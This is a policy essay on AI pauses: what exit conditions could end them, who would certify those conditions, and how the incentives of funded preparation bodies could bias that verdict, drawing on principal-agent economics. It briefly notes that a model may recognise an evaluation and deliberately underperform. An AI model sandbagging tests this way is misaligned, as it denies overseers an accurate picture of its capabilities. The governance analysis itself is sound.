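# Who certifies that an AI pause can end, and the incentives of the bodies paid to prepare

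## AI pauses, exit conditions and the people who judge them

An AI pause is a binding or voluntary halt, intended to be temporary, to training or using AI systems above some level of capability. It applies to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the models companies are building to surpass them. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Later proposals go much further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a worldwide halt that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that believes building superintelligent AI with present methods would probably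 cause human extinction.

Writers on AI pauses have mostly focused on the restrictions themselves. The mechanism for loosening or ending them "has received little attention", according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), although any government asked to sign would want to know how it could get out.

### What a pause stops, and what the time is for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would forbid new training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when the draft appeared. People could keep using existing models, and developers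 could keep building narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers build more capable AI without exceeding a cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that trend continued, a training run at the legal limit in two years would match one that uses nine times the limit today. Finke accepts that AI would go on improving under agreements that limit only computing power.

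Unlike a pause, pacing slows frontier AI development by rule without stopping it, often through successive thresholds. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his proposed rules would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland says he would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait, so even this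 modest rule requires someone to judge whether more time is needed.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wanted time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". This work includes protecting models from theft and misuse, strengthening institutions, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. MIRI's *Summary* of its strategy adds time for societies to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons.

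Some of the work done during a pause would go into developing the methods for judging whether the pause can end. These include evaluations, which test what a model can do and is inclined to do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes many existing tests as far too easy to show whether a model has catastrophic abilities. It proposes harder ones, such as testing whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and deploying a biological weapon. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The same paper recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, but it concedes that nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

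### Six kinds of exit condition

An exit condition is something that must be true before anyone may lift the pause, in whole or in part. Finke expects the limits to be relaxed in steps, and distinguishes the conditions for taking a step from those for ending the limits altogether. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found no criteria in any of them for ending the treaty once it had served its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

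The simplest exit condition is a date. Under the 2023 letter, the pause would have ended after six months, regardless of what anyone had learned by then.

A pause can also be set to end when a specific piece of work is finished. In a debate later that year about pausing, the researcher David Manheim suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to monitor frontier models. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, calls this a regulatory pause, because it could end once the agency exists, but the agency could exist on paper long before it works well.

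Other exit conditions depend on a measured property of AI systems. Finke uses as a model a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Many testers succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. An exit condition of this type might require a system above a stated capability to produce no harmful output in such a test. Much depends on the test, however. When the researchers later let anyone try to break a system, several people succeeded on all ten cases within five days.

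An exit condition based on a level of assessed risk is more ambitious, because it concerns the danger itself. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to keep large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that prevent safe flight and landing, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Finke imagines a council that estimates the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years, both with and without the limits in place. Such a council would not have decades of operating records to work from, and participants in the discussions behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* stressed that comparable numbers are hard to set.

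The last two kinds of condition, expert agreement and public consent, appear together in a one-sentence statement from October 2025 that tens of thousands of people signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text. Signatories want no superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Expert agreement differs from assessed risk because a council can settle on a risk estimate while the profession stays divided. The statement doesn't specify how to measure agreement or consent. A poll, a referendum and a parliamentary vote could give three different answers on whether the public consents.

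Real proposals tend to combine several of these conditions, and choosing among them involves a tradeoff between accuracy and verifiability. Finke grades each type of condition on both, where accuracy means how well it tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, and verifiability means how easily anyone can see that it holds. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy and high on verifiability, and progress in preparedness, which broadly covers safety research and society's resilience, high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. The grades are one author's qualitative judgement, but the pattern is plausible. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether the risks have been dealt with. The conditions that track the risks most closely also leave the most to the judgement of whoever applies them.

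### Finding, judging and deciding

Certifying that a pause can end usually combines three distinct acts: finding a fact, such as that a model passed a test; judging how much risk remains, given that fact and everything else; and deciding that the remaining risk is worth taking.

Suppose a law forbids training above some level until developers can build models that resist misuse. A testing laboratory attacks a new model for 3,000 hours and gets nothing harmful out of it. The testers are the right people to establish that. A panel of risk analysts then judges how far to rely on that result, given that real attackers will have far more time and stronger models may behave differently. They put the chance that resuming leads to a catastrophe within ten years at 1 in 500, but acknowledge that it could be 1 in 50. Testers and analysts know no better than other citizens whether a country should accept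 that chance for the sake of new medicines or to stay ahead of a rival, so a legislature or some other body that answers to the public should decide. Two legislatures could read the same report and decide differently without either being mistaken.

Regulators of other hazards have long drawn a similar line. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), written at the direction of the US Congress after disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, separated risk assessment from risk management. Assessment uses the facts to define a hazard's health effects, while management weighs the options and brings in economic, social and political concerns. In the terms used here, assessment covers finding and judging, and management covers deciding. Current standards have a similar division. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum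 et al., 2026) describes risk analysis as working out likelihood and consequences, and risk evaluation as determining whether the result is acceptable against criteria fixed beforehand. In nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, a government agency commonly sets those criteria, according to *Establishing AI risk thresholds* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank.

A National Research Council committee found in 1983 that judging a risk already involves policy choices. To estimate what a small dose of a chemical does to people, an assessor may have to extrapolate from large doses, and the choice of mathematical model may not rest on science alone. A pause creates a similar gap, because nobody has been allowed to build the systems whose safety is in question, and the evidence comes from weaker ones. The committee also wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual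 distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It expected separation to make assessments less responsive to what regulators needed, and saw no clear advantage for one administrative structure over another. The committee was considering chemicals, at a time when the assessing agencies did not depend on a temporary ban for their existence, but its advice is still a reason not to assume that one body with two tasks must do one of them badly.

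An AI pause involves roughly three roles. A preparation body is an agency, institute or company team funded to do the work that the pause allows time for. The certifier formally determines whether an exit condition is met, which may involve reading off a test result or judging the remaining risk. The deciding authority has the legal or practical power to lift the pause, with or without a certificate. It could be a legislature, a council of treaty states or, in a voluntary pause, a company's management. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* separates the roles inside a single government project, where technical teams would present a safety case and a board would have to approve the next stage by a supermajority. A law could also give two or all three roles to one body. It may include a default rule for what happens to the pause if nobody certifies anything by a set date.

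Economists call a person who makes a judgement on someone else's behalf an agent, and the person they make it for a principal. The agent knows more than the principal and has their own interests. When a driver asks a mechanic whether the brakes need replacing, the driver is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The mechanic knows more about brakes and also earns money by replacing them. Most mechanics may well be honest, but the driver cannot easily tell whether a mechanic who says yes is being honest or just wants the work. In a pause, the public and its representatives are in the driver's position.

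### Two ways to be wrong

A false release is lifting a pause when its conditions have not been met, and a false hold is keeping the pause when they have. Both terms depend only on whether the conditions were met, so a false release is still one even if no harm follows. If a date is the only condition, either error is unlikely, and the hard judgment falls to whoever picks the date.

Many people who favour a pause think a false release is much harder to reverse than a false hold. Scher and colleagues argue that humanity could probably survive most AI catastrophes, including wars and attacks with new weapons, but not the creation of systems able to disempower it permanently, after which nobody could reimpose the pause. A weaker form of the argument does not depend on extinction. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which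 takes more intrusive measures. A false hold looks milder because the deciding authority can correct it next month.

Critics reply that a pause meant to be temporary may not end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI) pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and Nora Belrose predicted that lifting an AI pause would turn into a "culture war issue" with little connection to safety research. A pause could also delay medical advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. States outside the pause may catch up. Computer chips would keep improving, so when the pause ended, companies could jump to much stronger systems at once, with less chance to find faults. Wrongly extending a pause for long enough could therefore make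 the eventual release more dangerous. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of death or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, but he still saw merit in short, carefully designed pauses.

Those percentages are one writer's guesses, and even supporters of a halt accept that it would mean giving up some benefits. The case for treating false release as the worse error is strongest when the alternative is waiting a few more months, and it weakens as the wait approaches decades.

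The main worry is that a body paid to prepare during a pause, if it also certifies when the pause can end, may keep finding the exit conditions unmet because its budget lasts only as long as the pause. It may instead find them met too early, because the companies and politicians it depends on want the pause to end.

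## Who would end the pause under the main proposals

How far that worry applies to a proposal depends on its exit condition, who certifies that it has been met, who pays the certifier, and the default rule. Most proposals since 2023 leave at least one of these unspecified.

### Two plans from 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause for at least six months. The pause depended only on a date, so no one had to be appointed or paid to certify that it could end. It could have lasted longer than six months, but unless governments stepped in, each company would have decided whether to extend its own pause.

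Later that year Alaga and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that pauses begin and end with tests. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. When a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and others like it, and other companies would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once someone had analysed the capability, the developer had put adequate precautions in place and the model had reached a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting that threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. They don't say where either threshold should be, and they expect whoever decides to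 need discretion.

The scheme has four versions, and in each a different party decides when to resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself, restrained only by public pressure. If the developers sign a contract with one another, they decide together, perhaps by vote, though a joint decision might break competition law. A company could also restart early by paying the contractual penalty. In the third version, all the developers hire the same auditor and promise not to resume until it gives permission. If the law requires pauses, a regulator decides when developers can resume, based on an auditor's recommendation.

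Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor particularly promising, and close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, and they thought outsiders would be less biased than a company's own staff. But they doubted that developers would want to give one organisation so much power, since a pause could cost developers billions of dollars in revenue. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals (now METR) could do the job. Companies could use several auditors instead, but the auditors would struggle to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

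Developers would commission the shared auditor and so would normally pay it. The auditor would have some protection because no single company could easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. But together the companies would be its main customers, and all of them would lose money for as long as it withheld permission.

### Consensus and consent as conditions

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence does not specify who would judge whether its two exit conditions have been met: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely, and "strong public buy-in". A sentence that tens of thousands of people are willing to sign has to omit such details, but a law or treaty based on it would need them.

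A survey is one way to measure scientific consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences about what would happen if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could cite that figure, while someone who wanted to lift it could cite the 62% who put the chance below 10%. Because the word "broad" doesn't settle which of them is right, a drafter would have to specify the question, the pass mark and whom to survey. The law might require, for example, that nine in ten of the researchers surveyed put the chance of losing control of a proposed system below one in 1,000.

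Who gets to vote could matter as much as the share of votes required. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey that asked 51 experts whether AI companies should scrutinise one another's work. On a scale from -2 to 2, respondents from leading AI companies gave the idea 1.2, academics 0.3 and people from civil society 0.2. The sample was too small for those differences to be statistically significant, but a real vote on superintelligence would probably produce a dispute over who counts as an expert. People who work at AI companies know the systems best, and many of them would also profit from resuming development.

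Governments could appoint a panel instead. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, assess the research, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Unlike a survey, a panel can read evidence and question developers. But whoever appoints the members influences the answer, and if the panel requires unanimity, a single member can keep the ban in place. No single survey respondent could do that, although with a pass mark of 90%, slightly more than a tenth of respondents could.

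Neither method deals with the need for the consensus to cover developers' behaviour as well as their techniques. A researcher might think that a technique for controlling superintelligence works and still doubt that competing companies would apply it carefully. Computer scientists have no special authority to judge how firms and governments will behave.

Public consent is harder still, because the statement does not specify which public. An opinion poll is cheap and easy to repeat, but the result depends on the wording. "Should the government let companies build AI that most experts consider safe?" and "Should the government let companies build AI that could escape human control?" might both describe the same decision fairly. A referendum has more legitimacy, but in many countries the government chooses the question and the date. A parliamentary vote would be the simplest legally, but few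 people would consider a one-vote majority strong buy-in.

Under a treaty, each country could hold its own vote. If every country had to agree, a no vote in one would keep the ban in place everywhere. If each country decided only for itself, companies could build superintelligence wherever voters had said yes, and people elsewhere would face the danger without having consented. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes acquaintances who worry about AI but are wary of involving the public at all, because they see it as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once roused. Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, doesn't think public involvement is very dangerous.

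Because both conditions must hold, opponents of resuming need to win only one of the two arguments. This makes the pause less likely to end too early and more likely to last too long, which many of the signatories would presumably accept.

### Two governments with a veto each

MIRI's draft agreement, published a month after the statement, describes its institutions in detail but its exit conditions only loosely. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to develop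 AI cautiously. World leaders might add others, such as dealing with unemployment or concentrations of power. Scher and colleagues present these conditions as a starting point for debate, so the drafters of a real agreement would still have to choose which ones to adopt.

The power to act on such conditions would belong to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would set policy and could appoint and dismiss the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would decide by consensus, and if its members couldn't agree, nothing would change. Each member could also veto any decision of the technical body. Either government could therefore keep the halt going indefinitely, even if every scientist on the technical body thought the danger had passed.

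The most formal way to end the halt would be to amend the agreement. According to MIRI's summary, fundamental changes need an amendment, which the Council must approve by consensus. The parties could propose one at the review conference held every three years.

The halt could also end gradually, without an amendment. The technical body can propose a higher limit on training, subject to the two governments' vetoes. It can also exempt activities that its head considers safe, including training runs above the main limit. After enough of these changes, companies could legally train superintelligence without anyone having certified that the conditions for ending the halt were met. The body's head can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

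Finally, a state can leave on twelve months' notice. During that year the Council and the technical body may act to ensure that the departing state cannot pursue superintelligence. But if that state is the United States or China, it still sits on the Council, where the consensus rule seems to let it block measures against itself. Neither government can lift the halt for everyone on its own, but the halt would probably end if either left. Leaving would still be risky, because the agreement authorises sanctions, and in extreme cases military action, against states that try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

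Council members also pay for the institutions, in shares that the Council sets. So at first the United States and China would fund the technical body, choose its head and hold a veto over its findings. Much of the body's work, such as tracking chips and controlling research, exists only because of the halt, so its staff might have reason to prolong the halt. But the two governments would have more power than the staff, and both would host companies that wanted to resume.

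*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread this power much more widely. Its fifteen-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council couldn't reach consensus on a new training limit within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members were enough for a valid meeting, so six governments could have raised the limit over the objections of both the United States and China. All the member states would have shared the cost.

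The two versions also differ on what happens when officials do nothing. Under the earlier text, a medium-sized training run could go ahead if the agency had not responded within thirty days, although the agency could extend its deadline as often as it wanted. Under the November draft, nobody can start such a run without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so training would not go ahead if officials were too overworked to respond.

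### Plans for slowing AI in the United States

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a halt, so their proposal includes no pause to end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international slowdown. In August, Lifland and colleagues from the same group set out four options the United States could adopt before any international deal.

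The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues call the ban a stopgap until rules that allow training again are in force. The government would therefore both produce the rules needed to end the ban and decide when they were ready.

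One possible set of rules would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions, so that outside auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Another possible rule would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under either approach, auditors would mostly have to check facts.

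The fourth option, a cap on assessed risk, requires much more from the people who enforce it. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that level for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. The pause would have no single end date, because each company could move ahead whenever the assessors put its risk below the limit and would have to hold back otherwise. Lifland and colleagues considered this the best option if the government carried it out well, but they warned that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for official malice or incompetence.

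By November, writers at the AI Futures Project were arguing that it was too early to rely on such judgements. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that the pressure to continue would be strong. Auditors would probably approve dangerous projects. Westover sees it as a smaller problem that they might also favour some companies over others or hold everyone back for too long. As a stopgap, Westover prefers rules that need less judgement, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

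In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose another such rule, in which an independent auditor checks how companies divide their computing power. They estimate that a 15% cap on the share used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They want governments to use that year to adopt either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. The cap is easy to check partly because it leaves the decision about when to resume to a later treaty.

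Lifland would begin with a pause in AI research and development, then have the United States negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This condition for ending the pause depends on China's intentions, which no test of an AI system can establish. The US president would probably judge those intentions with advice from intelligence agencies, while companies that wanted to restart would have an incentive to call the talks hopeless.

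### What two AI companies propose

Amodei, who rejects a pause, wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which ends automatically unless the agency extends it. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, those who want to resume have to persuade both governments.

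Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still prefers the government's judgement to the companies'.

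Anthropic's restraint is voluntary for now. It has said it will try a 14-day waiting period, which again ends on a date. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In that case, its own management would decide when to stop and when to restart.

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a plan that could amount to a series of pauses. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests tracking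 progress with a measure of how well a model predicts text.

If a developer cannot show enough, it presumably has to wait. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so the wait might never end. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems about right unless somebody outside the company can refuse to let it pass a threshold.

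OpenAI had come close to the same question in September, when it paused some of its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together. Such a mechanism might eventually provide someone to read the safety cases and reject the bad ones.

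### Whether to name a judge now

Some supporters of a halt would say that all this is premature. Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, and that a society which stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it would to a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She suggests that they seem to think present society is far more capable of acting than later ones. Trust in later decision-makers can also support waiting to name a judge, since whoever ends a pause will know how it went and what tests exist by then, and a judge chosen in 2026 might be badly suited to the job.

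Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives a reason to work out the mechanisms of pacing early. He thinks a full pause would be a blunder, but he expects the government to try some form of pacing in the near future, perhaps after a harmful incident. If no mechanisms are ready by then, he argues, policymakers will adopt a flawed one. The same reasoning applies to ending a pause. If the law doesn't say who decides, whoever holds power at the time will. In a voluntary pause, that means the managers of AI companies. Under the October 2025 statement, it could be any government that announced that scientists agreed and the public approved. This should particularly concern people who want a halt because they distrust companies and governments.

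The case for waiting to set the exit conditions is more persuasive than the case for waiting to decide who judges them. Nobody yet knows what good evidence of a safe superintelligence would look like, so fixing the test now could be a mistake. Deciding who appoints the judges, who pays them and how they vote doesn't require that knowledge, and Scher and colleagues do it in about a page. If an argument over the judges were holding up the halt, the urgency Grace describes would be a reason to wait. But leaving the question open could also delay the halt, because governments may be slower to join an agreement when they don't know who could release them from it.

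In the table, "not stated" means that the text is silent, and "implied" marks an answer that follows from the rest of the plan.

| Proposal | Exit condition | Certifier | Who pays the certifier | If nobody certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months pass | None needed | None needed | Companies may resume after six months (implied) |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Safety threshold reached | Each developer, all developers together, a shared auditor or a regulator | Developers, where they hire an auditor (implied) | Pause continues, unless it is voluntary |
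| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not stated | Not stated | Ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Several suggestions, details open | US-China Executive Council, by consensus | Council members | Halt continues |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No halt proposed | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
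| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: temporary ban | Replacement rules in force | US government (implied) | US government (implied) | Ban continues (implied) |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: risk cap | Assessed risk below the cap | Outside assessors | Not stated in the overview | Company holds back (implied) |
| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | None needed, but an agency may extend the wait | Public funds for the agency (implied) | Wait ends |
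| OpenAI, November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Developer waits (implied) |

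## How one body's interests shift its verdict

In several of these proposals, including a voluntary pause and the temporary US ban, whoever prepares for the end of the pause could also judge when it ends. The argument against this is that the preparation body's verdict will be biased, because the body knows more than the public about whether the exit conditions hold, it stands to gain or lose from the answer, and outsiders cannot easily check its judgment.

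Each premise is plausible but open to objection, and the conclusion also depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The argument doesn't show whether the body would prolong the pause or end it too early.

### What the body knows

A preparation body's staff know which safety methods they have tried, which failed and which tests they never ran. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed an influential model in which government agencies try to maximise their budgets. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, rejects that view of officials' motives but explains that, in the model, the agency knows what it can do and at what cost, while the legislature knows only how much it values the results. The agency can therefore exaggerate the cost of a smaller programme. A preparation body could similarly exaggerate how much work remains. If it asked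 for two more years, few legislators could tell whether one would be enough.

But the body may know little more than anyone else about the most important question, which is how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. In Gan's main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from a given model every 2.9 months. It would need about 17 months to bring the most advanced model under a ceiling of roughly 1% risk per month, or almost three years if the research were half as productive. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and a preparation body would also have to rely largely on judgement.

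This weakens the first premise, but the problem remains. When the evidence fits anything from one to three more years, staff can favour the estimate that suits them without saying anything they know to be false.

### What the body stands to gain or lose

Niskanen argued that an official's salary, power and public reputation tend to rise with the agency's budget. Even an official who cares mainly about improving the world needs money to do it. In one of Niskanen's numerical examples, a competitive industry would produce 100 units of a service and a budget-maximising agency about 167. The extra output would cost more than it was worth and use up all the benefit consumers would otherwise have received. Niskanen expected the main interest in continuing an agency "(or a war)" to come from the agency and its suppliers.

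Applying this theory to a pause extends it beyond its original subject, because Niskanen modelled how much an agency produces and explicitly left out how budget maximisation works over time. The politicians who fund the agency also matter. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen began his 1971 book by treating politicians as passive but later let them pursue their own interests. A legislature that wanted AI development to resume would be unlikely to stay passive if a body kept asking for more time.

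The body might not lose money when the pause ends. Somebody would have to monitor companies once they resumed training, and if the law gave that job to the preparation body, its budget could grow. It would then have a financial interest in ending the pause early. A law could also guarantee the body the same funding whether the pause continues or ends.

Officials can have a stake in the verdict even if their funding is secure. In Leaver (2007), *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, officials who otherwise want to serve the public dislike criticism, so they make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight. In an earlier version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (2002), regulated companies publicise the quality of decisions that go against them, and regulators who worry about their next job respond by favouring the companies more often. A preparation body could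 face similar pressure from AI companies that wanted to restart and from campaigners who wanted the pause to continue.

The second premise is therefore hard to avoid, but the direction of the bias depends on the law and on who complains most effectively.

### Whether anyone can check the verdict

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies what happens when a principal relies on a supervisor to report on someone else's work. In one example, a factory owner employs an engineer to inspect samples of a worker's output for faults. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can remove the engineer's reason to lie by paying the same amount whatever the report contains.

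The solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for a favourable report. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner sees only that the goods have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer. The reward can be something other than money. Tirole mentions defence contractors who hire officials they have dealt with, and foremen who cover for their workers in return for a quieter workshop. An AI company could offer a certifier's staff similar favours.

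A preparation body that loses its budget when it reports success fails Tirole's test even without secret rewards, because its income openly depends on its report. If it judges its own research, it is both the engineer and the worker, so it doesn't need to collude with anyone.

An unjustified refusal to end the pause is particularly hard to expose, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the pause had ended. A disastrous decision to end it would probably become obvious, even when the exit condition is hard to verify.

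Defenders of a single body could reply that concern for its reputation would keep it honest. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting consumers. That reputation brings public support, helps the agency recruit and persuades politicians to give it more discretion. Some observers say the FDA gained wider powers in 1962 partly because it had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects.

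Reputation works better when there are many decisions to learn from. Between 1950 and the time Carpenter was writing, the FDA received over 10,000 new drug applications, whereas a preparation body might decide on only one release. Reputation may also work poorly because, as Tirole notes, the person under supervision often knows what the supervisor saw, while the principal may need a very long relationship with the supervisor to judge their loyalty. So AI companies could be in a better position than the public to reward or punish a certifier.

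### Whether an interest produces a bias

Many people follow professional norms even when it costs them money, which is a serious objection to any theory in which officials care only about budgets. A safety researcher may care more about being right than about keeping a particular job, and colleagues would notice an invented test result. But these norms protect most when a profession agrees on what good work looks like, and no such agreement exists yet for safety cases. Norms could stop a researcher from hiding a failed test but still leave the researcher wide discretion in judging how much the remaining uncertainty matters.

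Separating the judges from the researchers may also produce less informed judgements. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines how committees of scientists assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about work in their own area but also biased about it, and the benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

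A draft of the same study, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, used data on almost 100,000 applications. It compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of members with permanent, more influential seats. Each additional permanent member among them raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. But ignoring these connections would have lowered the quality of funded research, measured by later citations and publications, by 2% to 3%.

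This is good evidence that impartiality can do more harm than good. It applies only partly to a pause, because a reviewer who favours a related project rarely depends on that decision for a job, and a poor grant does much less damage than a false release. In the model in Li's draft, expertise also stops helping if a reviewer's bias is too strong, because the committee then learns nothing from the recommendation and never funds the project.

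Interests can also shift an independent certifier's verdict. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), private oversight bodies are likely to recruit some of their experts from AI companies, and those experts may still have a financial interest in the companies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. They also note that in frontier AI, different parties already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. A separate certifier without access to the research or power over the outcome would be of little use.

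In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) assume that regulators pursue their own interests and show theoretically that dividing tasks among several of them can still help, because each then has less discretion to misuse. Whether this gain outweighs the loss of expertise depends on how biased a single body would be.

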